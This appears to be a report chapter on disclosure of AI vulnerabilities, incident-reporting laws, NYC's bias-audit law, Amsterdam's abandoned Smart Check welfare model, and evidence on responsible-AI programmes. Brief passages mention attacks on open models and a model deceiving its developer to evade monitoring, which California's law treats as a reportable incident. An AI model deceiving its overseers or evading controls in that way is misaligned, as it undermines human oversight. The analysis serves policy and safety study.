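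Attackers usually begin with reconnaissance, which is the reason for withholding information. If a company announces that it built its customer-service bot by adapting a certain open model, an attacker can download that model, develop an attack on it in private and then try the attack on the bot. The NCSC warns that details of a model's performance, architecture and training data can all help attackers in this way.

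The two documents agree more than their slogans suggest. The 2023 guidelines recommend that suppliers tell customers which risks they are accepting and how to use a component securely. They also advise against giving attackers unnecessary detail in a system's outputs, and treat documentation and records of failures as assets to protect. The NCSC accepts that sharing research and reporting attacks can make the whole industry more secure. Much of the apparent conflict disappears when a developer considers who would receive each piece of information, as in these examples.

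| Information | Who can use it for defence | What an attacker gains | Who should get it first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe settings | Customers | A way into systems that still use them | Customers |
| Name of the open model underneath | Customers checking whether a reported flaw affects them | A free copy to practise on | Customers and testers |
| An unfixed vulnerability | The developer | A working attack | The developer |
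| A vulnerability with a fix | Everyone who runs the system | An attack on anyone who hasn't updated | Everyone |

The NCSC's *Principles for the security of machine learning* (2022) suggest that developers review marketing material, privacy policies and academic papers before release, and consult people outside the security team. Reviewers should also consider how the company may use the model later, since a harmless detail about a research prototype could become useful to an attacker once the model is in a product.

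Selective disclosure has a practical limit, though. A service with a million customers can't tell them all something without telling some attackers too.

### What outside testers find

Researchers can test a published defence much more thoroughly than a secret one. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine newly published defences against evasion. Seven relied on making the model's gradients useless to an attacker. They defeated six of those seven completely and the other partly. If the designers had kept their methods secret, users might have gone on trusting the defences.

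Conventional software offers better evidence from products in use. *An Empirical Study of Vulnerability Rewards Programs* (Finifter, Akhawe and Wagner, 2013) examines the "bug bounties" that Google and Mozilla paid to outsiders who reported security flaws in their browsers. Over three years, Google paid about $580,000 for 501 reports on Chrome, or roughly $1,160 each. Outsiders' reports accounted for 28% of the vulnerabilities Google fixed and listed in its security advisories, and 24% of Mozilla's. Some of these flaws might have been found anyway, but the contribution is large for the money.

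Outsiders can also test an AI service without knowing how it works, if they have access to it. In July 2026 the nonprofit FAR.AI launched a public ranking of the safeguards on leading models, and its announcement, *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard Revealing Hundredfold Gap* (2026), points to very large differences between them. A buyer can use such a ranking to choose a model. Only repeated tests will show whether the ranking also leads developers to improve the weaker safeguards.

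### When should a vulnerability become public?

Publishing a flaw puts pressure on the developer to fix it but also tells attackers about it. Let a₀ be the number of attacks per week if the flaw stays unpublished and T₀ the number of weeks until users have a fix. Let a₁ and T₁ be the same quantities if someone publishes it. Publication reduces the total number of attacks if

a₁T₁ < a₀T₀, or equivalently a₁/a₀ < T₀/T₁

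So publication reduces the total number of attacks before a fix only if it shortens the wait by a larger factor than it increases the attack rate. If publication raises attacks from 10 a week to 100 but cuts the wait from 50 weeks to four, the total falls from 500 to 400. If the fix takes ten weeks instead, the total doubles to 1,000.

Researchers have measured both the benefits and the risks of disclosing vulnerabilities in ordinary software. Arora, Krishnan and colleagues (2010), in *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior*, found that disclosure made a vendor nearly two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. If that likelihood is constant over time, disclosure cuts the average wait for a patch to about 40% of its previous length. Disclosing a vulnerability before a patch exists would then reduce the total number of attacks during the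 wait only if the rate of attacks rose by a factor of less than about 2.5.

Attacks often rise by far more after disclosure. *Before We Knew It* (Bilge and Dumitraş, 2012) studied flaws that attackers had exploited before anyone disclosed them. These attacks had gone on for 312 days on average, so secrecy had not protected the victims. But after disclosure, the number of attacks grew by a factor of between 2 and 100,000. The two studies cover different flaws, and a few early attacks on carefully chosen targets may do more damage than thousands of crude ones. Still, the figures support the usual compromise, in which the finder tells the developer privately and sets a date for publication, to keep pressure on the developer without revealing the flaw to attackers immediately.

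Disclosure is harder to time for AI than for other software. A programmer can often remove a software flaw completely, but a model trained to refuse one kind of harmful prompt may still comply when the wording changes slightly, so T₁ could be very long. The same prompt may also work on other companies' models, so telling only one developer leaves the others exposed. Both problems are reasons to give private notice to more developers, and for longer, than is normal for software.

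### Learning from incidents and legal pressure

Information about past attacks can help defenders decide what to fix first. CISA publishes a catalogue of software flaws that attackers are known to have exploited, and US federal agencies must fix them by set dates. The security company Bitsight (2024), in *A Global View of the CISA KEV Catalog*, found that organisations took a median of 174 days to fix flaws in the catalogue and 621 days to fix others. The catalogue can't explain the whole difference, because organisations would have had good reason to fix the listed flaws quickly anyway.

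A cleaner estimate comes from American laws that require companies to tell people when their data has leaked. States adopted these laws at different times, so *Do Data Breach Disclosure Laws Reduce Identity Theft?* (Romanosky, Telang and Acquisti, 2011) could compare changes in states with and without them. It found that the laws reduced identity theft caused by data breaches by an average of 6.1%. Companies may have caused this modest reduction by improving their security to avoid embarrassment, or people who were warned may have protected themselves, for example by watching their bank accounts.

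The second cause may be weaker for AI. Someone whose card number leaks can cancel the card, but a loan applicant who learns that an attacker poisoned the lender's model can do little except ask for a new decision. Disclosure would help her mostly if it made the lender more careful.

### The Foundation Model Transparency Index

The best-known measure of what AI developers disclose is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which gives companies one point for each of 100 kinds of information they publish about their main model and how they run it. (A foundation model is a large, general-purpose model that people build other products on.) The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies. IBM came first with 95, and xAI and Midjourney came last with 14 each. The average was 41, down from 58 in 2024.

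The fall may partly reflect changes to the index rather than growing secrecy. Only nine of the 100 indicators stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers made several others stricter. They also scored four companies for the first time. But there are other signs that transparency declined. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that 30% of the companies contacted agreed to submit a report, compared with 74% a year earlier. Some companies also stopped publishing certain information. In 2024, for example, AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy it used for training, but it did not do so in 2025.

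Several of the new indicators concern security. They cover whether a developer runs a bug bounty, explains how to report vulnerabilities, states its policy on legal action against well-meaning researchers, and discloses major security incidents. Companies averaged 43% on the group of indicators that includes these. Another indicator covers whether users can see the reasoning a model writes out before it answers. Developers also use this reasoning to oversee their models, but it is becoming less useful for that as newer models solve more problems without writing their reasoning down.

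Eight of the 13 companies disclosed how they protect their model's weights from theft. An earlier study had found no public information on this from 11 of 16 companies that had promised the US government to secure their weights. Wan and colleagues credit the index with prompting some of the new disclosures, and think that publishing this level of detail does little or no harm to security. Anthropic and Google apparently agree, since both disclosed how they protect their weights despite citing security as a reason to withhold other information.

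A high score doesn't mean a model is secure. A company earns the same point on the weights indicator whether its protections are weak or strong, as long as it describes them. On some indicators, a company earns the point by stating that it lacks the information and naming who has it. The index is a better measure of how much outsiders can check, and it shows that they can check little. Three companies published tests of how well their safeguards work, but none released enough detail for others to repeat them.

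Comparing index scores with the results of attacks would test more directly whether transparent developers have more secure models. But with only 13 companies, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.55 to be statistically significant. Even a strong correlation wouldn't prove that transparency and security affect each other, because IBM and the two other top scorers sell mainly to businesses, which may demand both.

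### New York City's bias-audit law

Requiring disclosure can't improve anything if employers don't comply, as New York City found with Local Law 144. The law covers software that employers use to screen job applicants or choose people for promotion. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) has enforced it since 5 July 2023, according to DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*.

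According to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026), an employer must have an independent auditor test its AI hiring tool for bias every year, post a summary of the results on its website, and notify candidates that it will use the tool. The auditor calculates how often the tool selects people of each sex, race and ethnicity, or how highly it scores them, and compares the groups using impact ratios like the 0.75 in the earlier loan example. Penalties can reach $1,500 per violation per day. However, the law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer can publish a poor result and keep using the tool, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

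Auditors also have a lot of freedom. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) points out that the law leaves open how they get access to the algorithm, which evidence they collect and how they interpret it. They may even exclude certain periods of past data if they disclose the exclusion.

Few employers have published information about their AI systems. In *Null Compliance* (Wright, Muenster and colleagues, 2024), 155 students checked the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. They found 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices to candidates (3.3%).

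Nobody can tell how many of the other employers broke the law, because some may not use such software and others may have decided that theirs isn't covered. The law applies only if a tool's output is the sole factor in a decision, outweighs every other factor or overrides another conclusion. Consumer Reports' *New Research* notes that companies essentially judge this for themselves. An employer with an embarrassing audit therefore has a reason to decide that its software has only a minor influence, so the published reports may be unusually favourable.

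Enforcement did little to correct this. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, called it "ineffective" after reviewing its first two years. DLA Piper reports that the DCWP had checked 32 companies and found one problem, while the comptroller's staff found at least 17 possible problems at the same companies. The department relied on complaints from the public, but 75% of the auditors' test calls to the city's hotline never reached the department. The DCWP accepted most of the comptroller's recommendations, including better handling of complaints and more demonstrations of the tools.

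Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026), a November briefing for companies, describes a larger budget, a new research and analytics division, and a commissioner, Sam Levine, who has made algorithmic decisions an early priority.

Even with full compliance, the public would learn almost nothing about security. For example, an applicant might hide keywords in white text on a white background so that the software reads them but a recruiter doesn't see them. The impact ratios wouldn't show whether this trick works.

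### Incident-reporting laws

California and the EU have gone further by requiring some developers to report serious incidents. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers of models trained with the most computing power. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours.

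The definition leaves out much that a security engineer would want to know. Theft of a model's weights counts only if it results in death or injury, so a foreign spy could steal a developer's most valuable model and the developer might have no duty to report it under this law. The definition does include a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

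The largest developers must also publish a safety framework that explains, among other things, how they protect unreleased weights. They may redact details to protect cybersecurity, but they must describe what kind of information they removed and why, and keep the unredacted version for five years. This is close to the compromise in the official guidance, because the public can learn that a protection exists without learning how to defeat it.

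Article 73 of the EU's AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents to national authorities, normally within 15 days, once the postponed high-risk rules apply. Article 55 already requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office "without undue delay". A voluntary code of practice, which most large developers have signed, sets deadlines of two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure and five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of a model's weights. Unlike California's law, the code covers thefts that cause no injury.

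Neither law has yet produced public figures that could show whether incidents are becoming rarer. California exempts the reports from its public-records law, and its first anonymised summary isn't due until 2027. The EU's reports also go to officials. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) describes a wider shift towards private disclosure, which it argues can't create public trust on its own.

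Private reports may be enough for security if officials act on them. An agency that learned of an attack on one developer could warn the others without publishing the method. But outside testers can't study confidential reports, and customers can't use them to avoid developers whose systems have failed. Publishing a short account after the developer fixes the problem would give both groups some of this information, with little downside. Even then, the number of reports would be hard to interpret, since a developer that looks harder for incidents will find more of them.

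## Does careful ethical design hold up once a system is in use?

Incident reports seldom include details of how carefully a developer worked before the incident, but there is a much fuller record for Smart Check, the city of Amsterdam's model for screening welfare applications. The city developed it between 2019 and 2023 and followed most of the usual advice on ethical design. It then tried the model on real applicants, got worrying results on bias, and abandoned it.

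The case is a test of fairness and reliability. Nobody reported testing whether a dishonest applicant could lower their score, for example by hiding savings, so the pilot's failure is not evidence about security against attack.

### How the city built Smart Check

Dutch authorities wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of childcare benefit fraud, partly because of an algorithm, and the government resigned over the scandal in 2021. Amsterdam therefore had good reason to be careful, and the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how the city tried to build a fairer system.

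When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker checks the application for irregularities and can pass it to investigators, who may demand bank records or visit the applicant's home. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. The city wanted Smart Check to take over the caseworker's first screening and send fewer people to the investigators, who would then find errors in a larger share of the cases they received. The city hoped this would save €2.4 million a year.

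The developers chose an "explainable boosting machine", which adds up a separate contribution from each feature of an application (and sometimes from pairs of features), so staff can see what raised a score. The model used 15 features, including past benefit applications, total assets and the number of addresses on file. It did not use gender, nationality or age, and the developers tried to avoid stand-ins for them, such as postcodes. The model flagged any application that scored above 0.56. According to *Researchworthiness*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register, an enforcement officer then checked whether the application needed investigation. A second officer investigated, and another employee made the final decision.

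The city's data protection officer, its Personal Data Commission and the consulting firm Deloitte all approved the project, but the Participation Council, an advisory body of welfare recipients and their advocates, did not. According to openresearch.amsterdam, a site about the city's research, the developers dropped several features the council objected to, including year of birth. In March 2022 the council asked the city to stop the project altogether, but the city continued. The council had argued that only about 3% of applications were fraudulent, too few to justify processing everyone's data in this way.

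### Choosing a measure of fairness

Journalists at Lighthouse Reports obtained the model and published an analysis of its errors in *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. European privacy law prevented the city from handing over applicants' records, so city staff ran the journalists' tests and returned the totals. The table gives the first model's results for applicants with and without Dutch nationality.

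| Measure | How to calculate it | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | All flags ÷ everyone in the group | 34.58% | 53.04% |
| False discovery rate | Wrong flags ÷ all flags | 39.60% | 33.33% |
| False positive share | Wrong flags ÷ everyone in the group | 13.70% | 17.68% |
| False positive rate | Wrong flags ÷ people who needed no investigation | 25.86% | 43.88% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants on three of these measures, but against Dutch applicants on the false discovery rate, because flags on Dutch applicants were more often wrong.

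The city chose to equalise the false positive share because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly. This measure was also easier to calculate, because the city had to check only the flagged applications. To calculate a false positive rate, it would also have needed to know how many unflagged applications were in order.

The choice has a less obvious drawback, which depends on the base rates, or the share of each group that needed investigation. Wrongly flagged people made up 13.70% of all Dutch applicants and 25.86% of those who needed no investigation. So 53% of Dutch applicants (13.70 ÷ 25.86) needed no investigation, and their base rate was 47%. For non-Dutch applicants, the same calculation (17.68 ÷ 43.88) gives 40%, so their base rate was 60%.

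Suppose the city had equalised the false positive share at 14%, so that the same proportion of all applicants in each group was wrongly flagged. An honest Dutch applicant would have had a 26% chance (14/53) of a wrongful flag, while an honest non-Dutch applicant would have had a 35% chance (14/40).

### Why an imperfect model can't equalise everything

A model can find the same share of the people who need investigation in two groups, and have the same share of wrong flags in each, yet have very different false positive rates. Suppose it screens 1,000 Dutch applicants, 470 of whom need investigation, and 1,000 non-Dutch applicants, 600 of whom do. In each group it finds half of those who need investigation, and one in three of its flags is wrong. It then correctly flags 235 Dutch applicants and wrongly flags about 118 of the 530 who needed no investigation, a false positive rate of 22%. In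 the non-Dutch group it correctly flags 300 and wrongly flags 150 of the 400 who needed no investigation, a rate of 37.5%.

The general rule follows from counting the same flags in two ways. Let p be a group's base rate, FPR its false positive rate, FNR its false negative rate and FDR its false discovery rate. Correct flags make up p(1 − FNR) of the group, and wrong flags make up (1 − p)FPR. The ratio of wrong flags to correct ones is also FDR/(1 − FDR), so

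(1 − p)FPR / [p(1 − FNR)] = FDR/(1 − FDR)

and therefore

FPR = [p/(1 − p)] × [FDR/(1 − FDR)] × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same FDR and FNR but different base rates, only the first factor differs, so their false positive rates must differ. The exceptions are a model that never flags anyone wrongly, which makes both false positive rates zero, and a model that never flags anyone correctly.

*Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) used an equivalent formula to explain a dispute over COMPAS, an American score that predicts whether defendants will reoffend. Critics pointed out that black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to get a high-risk label. Defenders replied that the label was equally reliable for both groups. Both were right, because the groups' reoffending rates in the data differed, at 51% for black defendants and 39%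 for white defendants.

A worked example in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) shows that when a score means the same probability in both groups and everyone faces the same threshold, the group with the higher base rate gets more false positives and fewer false negatives. Amsterdam's first model fits this pattern, as it missed about 41% of the non-Dutch applications that needed investigation and 56% of the Dutch ones. Some of the gap in false positives could therefore have arisen even if the scores were accurate. But the base rates came from officials' judgements about who needed investigating, and if those judgements were biased, an "accurate" score would reproduce the bias.

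### Reweighting, and what it cost

The city tested the first model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. The model was about 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch nationality than people with it, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one.

To correct this, the developers changed how much weight each past case had in training. They gave less weight to cases that had needed investigation if the applicant had a non-Western nationality, and more if the applicant had a Western one. They did the reverse for cases that had needed no investigation. This weakened the model's association between errors and features common among non-Western applicants.

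In tests, the correction made the false positive shares for Western and non-Western applicants almost equal. However, the gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch applicants grew substantially, as did the gap in wrongful flags between full-time parents and other people. The developers had not tried to correct differences by sex or parenthood.

The formula rules out exact equality on every measure, but all the gaps between the groups can still shrink together. Lighthouse Reports therefore goes too far in concluding that reducing bias by one definition will always increase it by another. For example, the gaps all shrink with a hypothetical model for the same 2,000 applicants that correctly flags 141 Dutch applicants and wrongly flags 86. In the non-Dutch group, it correctly flags 150 and wrongly flags 75.

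| Measure | Gap in the first model | Gap in the hypothetical model |
|---|---|---|
| Share flagged | 18.5 points | 0.2 points |
| False discovery rate | 6.3 points | 4.6 points |
| False positive share | 4.0 points | 1.1 points |
| False positive rate | 18.0 points | 2.5 points |
| False negative rate | 14.8 points | 5.0 points |

Every gap is smaller, although the flags are hardly more reliable than the first model's. The price is that the model misses 70% to 75% of the applications that need investigation. (Whether the city could have built such a model from its 15 features is a separate question.)

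In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) studied this more generally and found that when base rates differ by less than 20 percentage points, many combinations of error rates keep the groups within five points of each other on all three measures. Amsterdam's base rates differed by 13 points. The researchers also searched five real datasets for lists of people to flag, and often found lists that stayed within five points on all three measures. For one Ukrainian exam, where the base rates were 27% for rural students and 9% for urban ones, no list did. The searches used the true outcomes, so they prove that fair lists exist but not that a model could find them without knowing those outcomes.

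Developers can at least compare models for fairness before choosing one. *Be Intentional About Fairness!* (2025) finds that models with nearly the same accuracy can differ a good deal in fairness, and that searching among them for the fairest works much better than choosing one for accuracy alone.

### What happened in the pilot

The city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the reweighted model in the spring and summer of 2023. In internal tests before the pilot, the model had appeared 20% more accurate than caseworkers.

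The bias had now reversed. The model was 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, whereas the first model had been 14% more likely to wrongly flag men. It was also more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than non-Dutch ones. It sent more people for investigation than caseworkers had, though it was meant to send fewer, and its flags were about as reliable as theirs.

The account on openresearch.amsterdam is more favourable. According to the city's final evaluation, the model seemed to perform better than the old method and produced fewer false positives, and the bias analysis was inconclusive. The two accounts are hard to reconcile. Lighthouse Reports notes that the model completely replaced the caseworkers' screening during the pilot, so the city had no direct comparison. The journalists' analysis has weaknesses too, since the city couldn't fully reproduce some of its earlier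 results when it reran them.

Either way, the city had not shown that the model was fair. Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the project in November 2023 because the city couldn't be certain of preventing discrimination. A month earlier, the city's executive had accepted its audit office's advice to discuss with the council how certain the city should aim to be about bias (Gemeente Amsterdam, *Bestuurlijke reactie op rekenkamerrapport Algoritmen*, 2023). The auditors had found that the city's general rules for algorithms adequately covered 49 of 61 relevant risks.

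### Why didn't the test results carry over?

The threshold is the most likely reason for the extra investigations. More than half of the 3,400 past cases in the training data were labelled "investigation-worthy", but caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with. Suppose the score was an accurate probability when half of the cases needed investigation. If the real share was 7% and nothing else changed, an applicant who scored 0.56 would have about a 9% chance of needing investigation. To keep the threshold's original meaning, the city would have had to raise it to about 0.94. The pilot's flags were right more often than this calculation implies, so the real share was probably above 7%, but the threshold could still have been much too low. The police found with face searches that a threshold is easy to change and that changing it alters who bears the errors.

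But a lower base rate doesn't explain why the nationality bias reversed. In *Fairness Under Group-Conditional Prior Probability Shift*, Asiaee and Aryan (2026) prove that if only the base rates change, each group's false positive rate stays the same. The city's measure, the false positive share, can still change. In the earlier example, where both groups had a false positive share of 14%, the false positive rates were 26% for Dutch applicants and 35% for non-Dutch applicants. If both base rates fell to 7%, the model would wrongly flag about 25% of all Dutch applicants and 33% of all non-Dutch applicants. That would be a bias against non-Dutch applicants, the opposite of what the pilot found.

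Something else must have changed, or chance played a part. The applicants may have differed from the people the model learned from. Officials had already chosen those people for investigation, whereas the city used the model on everyone who applied. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (Ulichney and Coston, 2026) explains that this is risky because a model can do well on the cases with known outcomes and badly on kinds of people who are rare among them. The paper proposes a correction that gives more weight to the known cases that resemble the new population. In tests on hospital records, it estimated errors more accurately than simpler methods. The correction fails if officials chose whom to investigate for reasons missing from the data, such as a hunch about an applicant's manner.

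The labels are another possible cause. The city admitted that "investigation-worthy" was open to interpretation, which makes its construct validity doubtful. Officials who checked the first model's flags also knew that their verdicts would not affect applicants, whereas verdicts in the pilot did. If this led officials to judge some groups differently, the measured bias could change even if the model treated everyone as before.

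Chance could account for some of the reversal. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 10% of men (80) and 12.2% of women (about 98), a relative difference of 22%. A gap at least this large would arise by chance in about one pilot in six. If the rates were 20% and 24.4%, it would arise in only about one in 30. Anyone who compares many groups is also likely to find a large gap somewhere by chance.

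The city could have separated these causes by investigating a random sample of unflagged applications and having two officials judge each case independently. A longer pilot would have reduced the role of chance. But these steps would have cost money and subjected more honest people to investigation.

### The lessons people drew

Hans de Zwart, a digital rights advocate who advised the city, thought no amount of testing could rescue the project. He had warned that a model corrected for nationality might still be unfair to migrant women, or to migrant women in certain neighbourhoods, and that such biases would be hard to detect. In his view, the city had done "everything that the responsible-AI world recommends" in pursuit of a bad idea. He asked why the city didn't build an algorithm to find people who were entitled to welfare but hadn't applied.

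Paul de Koning, who managed the pilot, wanted perhaps another 12 months to test and improve the model. Harry Bodaar, a welfare policy adviser to the city, said the city would not use AI to evaluate applicants again. Elisabeth IJmker, a member of the city council, worried that all the protocols had obscured political questions, such as when profiling is justified, and wondered what else the money could have paid for. The city estimated the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte.

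De Zwart's objection is strongest on whether the city should have built the system at all, which a bias test can't decide. But the tests exposed the first model's bias before it affected anyone, and after about 1,600 applications the pilot stopped a system that the city couldn't show to be fair. Rotterdam used a risk-scoring system on welfare recipients from 2017 to 2021, according to *rotterdam risk score*, and it appeared to discriminate by gender and language skill. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to test whether its model disproportionately flagged vulnerable groups.

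Two cities are too few to show how often careful design leads to a better result, and there are few others to compare them with. *Applied and Filtered* (2026), an audit of a public employment agency based on five years of real decisions, notes that independent evaluations of deployed public systems are still uncommon.

Stopping Smart Check didn't give applicants a fair process either. Amsterdam went back to its caseworkers, who were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals, according to the city's own tests. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who worked on the model, called this "a bit like no decision". The city promised a report on human bias in the welfare process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

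## Do organisations that adopt ethical design have fewer incidents?

Amsterdam followed most of the usual advice with Smart Check and still couldn't show that the model was fair. But one project is weak evidence about the many organisations that now run "responsible AI" programmes. Consultants and business surveys link these programmes to better results, including fewer incidents (events in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did). Nobody appears to have published a controlled or quasi-experimental study that compares incident rates in similar organisations with and without such a programme.

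A fair comparison needs organisations that are alike apart from how they design AI, and a practice defined precisely enough for an outsider to check who follows it. "Responsible AI" is too vague, since the label can cover anything from a page of principles to months of testing. Researchers also need a count of incidents and a count of the systems or uses in which incidents could have happened. Suppose firms with a programme had 12 incidents among 600 AI systems in a year, and firms without one had 8 among 100. The first group had more incidents but a much lower rate:

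rate ratio = (12/600) ÷ (8/100) = 2% ÷ 8% = 0.25

Even that would be weak evidence if the first group used AI to sort email and the second used it to approve loans. Assigning the programme at random would solve this, because chance spreads risky uses about evenly between large groups. Where random assignment isn't possible, researchers can run a quasi-experiment using a change that reached some organisations before others, as the study of American breach-notification laws did.

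### Does reading a code of ethics change decisions?

Researchers have run randomised experiments on the easiest practice, giving developers a code of ethics to read. In *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill tested the code of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional body for computer scientists. They asked 63 students and 105 professional developers to imagine joining a company as lead developer. About half read that the company's culture was based on strong ethical standards. The others read that it was based on the ACM code, and saw a short version of the code with a link to the full text.

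Everyone then considered 11 dilemmas, most of them adapted from questions that developers had posted online. For each, they chose between two actions or said they were unsure. The code made no statistically significant difference to the answers on any dilemma, among either students or professionals.

One dilemma, which concerned security fairly directly, was whether to copy company data to a personal hard drive to work on at home. Among professionals, 10% of those who saw the code chose to copy the data, compared with 11% of those who didn't. Another dilemma resembled the Volkswagen scandal, in which engineers wrote software that made cars run cleanly only during emissions tests. Judging by the published counts, 43% of the professionals who saw the code would have written such software, compared with 38% of those who didn't.

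The experiment was too small to exclude a moderate effect. With about 50 professionals in each group, a difference on a single question had to be about 27 percentage points for the experiment to have an 80% chance of detecting it. On one question about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals who saw the code chose the first option, compared with 50% of the others, but even that gap was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing many questions. The control group had also read that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measured the effect of adding the code to a general appeal to ethics.

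A later trial had the same result. In *Codes of ethics in IT*, Kluge Corrêa, Santos and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 225 IT students and professionals to see a multimedia version of the ACM code or not. They found no measurable difference in how the two groups answered ethical dilemmas and questions about their own morals. They suggest testing more active ways of teaching a code.

Examples may work better than rules. In McNamara and colleagues' experiment, none of the 19 students who recognised the Volkswagen story would have written the cheating software, compared with 12 of the other 44. But the researchers didn't control which students knew the story, and those who follow such news may have been more careful anyway.

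These trials give good reason to doubt that publishing a code of ethics does much by itself. They are much weaker evidence about programmes that also test systems and give someone the authority to stop a release. Neither trial counted incidents.

### Business simulations and surveys

The consulting firm PwC has announced, based on a computer simulation of hypothetical companies, that a robust responsible AI programme reduces incidents by as much as half. *Quantifying the value of Responsible AI* (Golbin-Blumenfeld, Bernard and De Lallo, 2025) describes the simulation, which compared two sets of companies. One set spent just enough on AI safeguards to comply with the rules of its industry, and the other spent a further 10% of its AI budget on responsible AI. The simulation covered five years and tens of thousands of scenarios, using 22 variables.

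One of the simulation's variables was "RAI effectiveness", or how well responsible AI works. If the modellers assume that safeguards prevent incidents, simulated firms with more safeguards will have fewer incidents, and the result can't confirm the assumption. A simulation like this can help work out what an effect of a given size would be worth. Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues describe their results as "directional rather than exact", but the direction also depends on their assumptions. PwC sells advice on responsible AI, so it has an interest in the answer.

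The starting rate of incidents is not much better supported. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI, recorded 233 incidents for 2024. The team divided this number by about a million organisations that use AI, which gave a rate of 0.02%. They assumed that the database holds a tenth of publicised incidents and that unpublicised incidents are ten times as common as publicised ones, which raised the rate to 2% a year. If both multipliers were 3 instead of 10, the rate would be about 0.2%, and if both were 30, it would be 18%.

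Insurance Journal's *Responsible AI Deployment Linked to Better Business Outcomes* (2025) reports that the accounting firm EY surveyed 975 senior executives at companies with more than $1 billion in annual revenue. Executives whose companies monitored AI in real time were 34% more likely to report better revenue growth and 65% more likely to report better cost savings. Monitoring may have helped, but companies that are already doing well can also afford it more easily. Confident executives may also give favourable answers about both their monitoring and their results.

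The survey can't show whether responsible AI prevents losses altogether, because 99% of the companies reported losing money through AI-related risks, leaving about ten without a loss to compare with the rest. EY also asked the executives to pick the right controls for five AI risks, and only 12% on average answered correctly.

A smaller academic survey has similar limits. In *Responsible AI Management*, Hirsch, Ott and Westover-Munoz asked American data-governance professionals in 2023 what value their companies got from managing AI responsibly. All reported at least some value, and almost 40% reported "a lot" or "a great deal". But the researchers invited more than 35,000 people and received only 75 usable responses, mostly from large companies. They acknowledge that companies with well-developed programmes may have been more likely to reply. The technology company Cisco funded the work.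 The survey measured perceived value and did not compare incident rates.

Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) covers another survey, run by McKinsey with the AI Index, that did ask about incidents in two successive years. Between 2024 and 2025, the share of businesses with no responsible AI policies fell from 24% to 11%, but the share of organisations reporting an incident stayed at 8%. Among those that had incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. The policies may have failed to help, or they may have offset the risk from growing use of AI. Companies with new policies may also have become better at noticing incidents.

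The sources also disagree enormously about how common incidents are:

| Basis of the estimate | Organisations affected |
|---|---|
| Incidents in the public database, divided by organisations using AI | 0.02% a year |
| The same figure after Golbin-Blumenfeld and colleagues adjusted it | 2% a year |
| Organisations reporting an incident, according to Stanford HAI | 8% |
| Large companies reporting a financial loss from AI-related risks, according to Insurance Journal | 99% |

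Different definitions of an incident explain much of this. EY counted breaches of regulations and setbacks to sustainability goals, which few people would submit to an incident database. A company with the same AI systems could therefore fall at either end of the table, depending on the definition used.

### Why incident databases can't supply rates

Companies don't choose what goes into public databases, which is an advantage, but journalists and volunteers do. Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025), in *From Incidents to Insights*, analysed all 962 incidents then in the AI Incident Database and 4,743 related reports. They warn that the incidents are not a representative sample, because the database depends almost entirely on English-language media, which favour surprising or controversial events, and because a few people have submitted hundreds of reports each. One prolific contributor described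 stopping work on an incident when new articles no longer added anything interesting or when time ran out.

Famous companies therefore attract more entries. Sixteen large technology companies built or operated the AI in 35% of the incidents, and 41 entries were crashes involving Tesla cars. The 233 incidents for 2024 almost certainly involved fewer than 233 firms, although PwC's calculation implies a different firm for each. In 9.4% of the incidents, nobody had identified either the developer or the operator, so researchers can't tell whether the organisation responsible had an ethics programme. Most of these incidents involved deepfakes.

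The entries don't usually describe how a company designed its system either. The database's editors have tried to collect official responses from developers and operators, as cyber security databases do. They had tagged 163 reports as responses, but Richards and colleagues found that 97% of these didn't meet the editors' definition. Many recorded the reactions of victims or politicians, or a company's remarks to a journalist. Even the few official responses contained almost nothing about what the company had learned. Aviation databases, which inspired the project, are much more informative because specialist investigators examine each accident.

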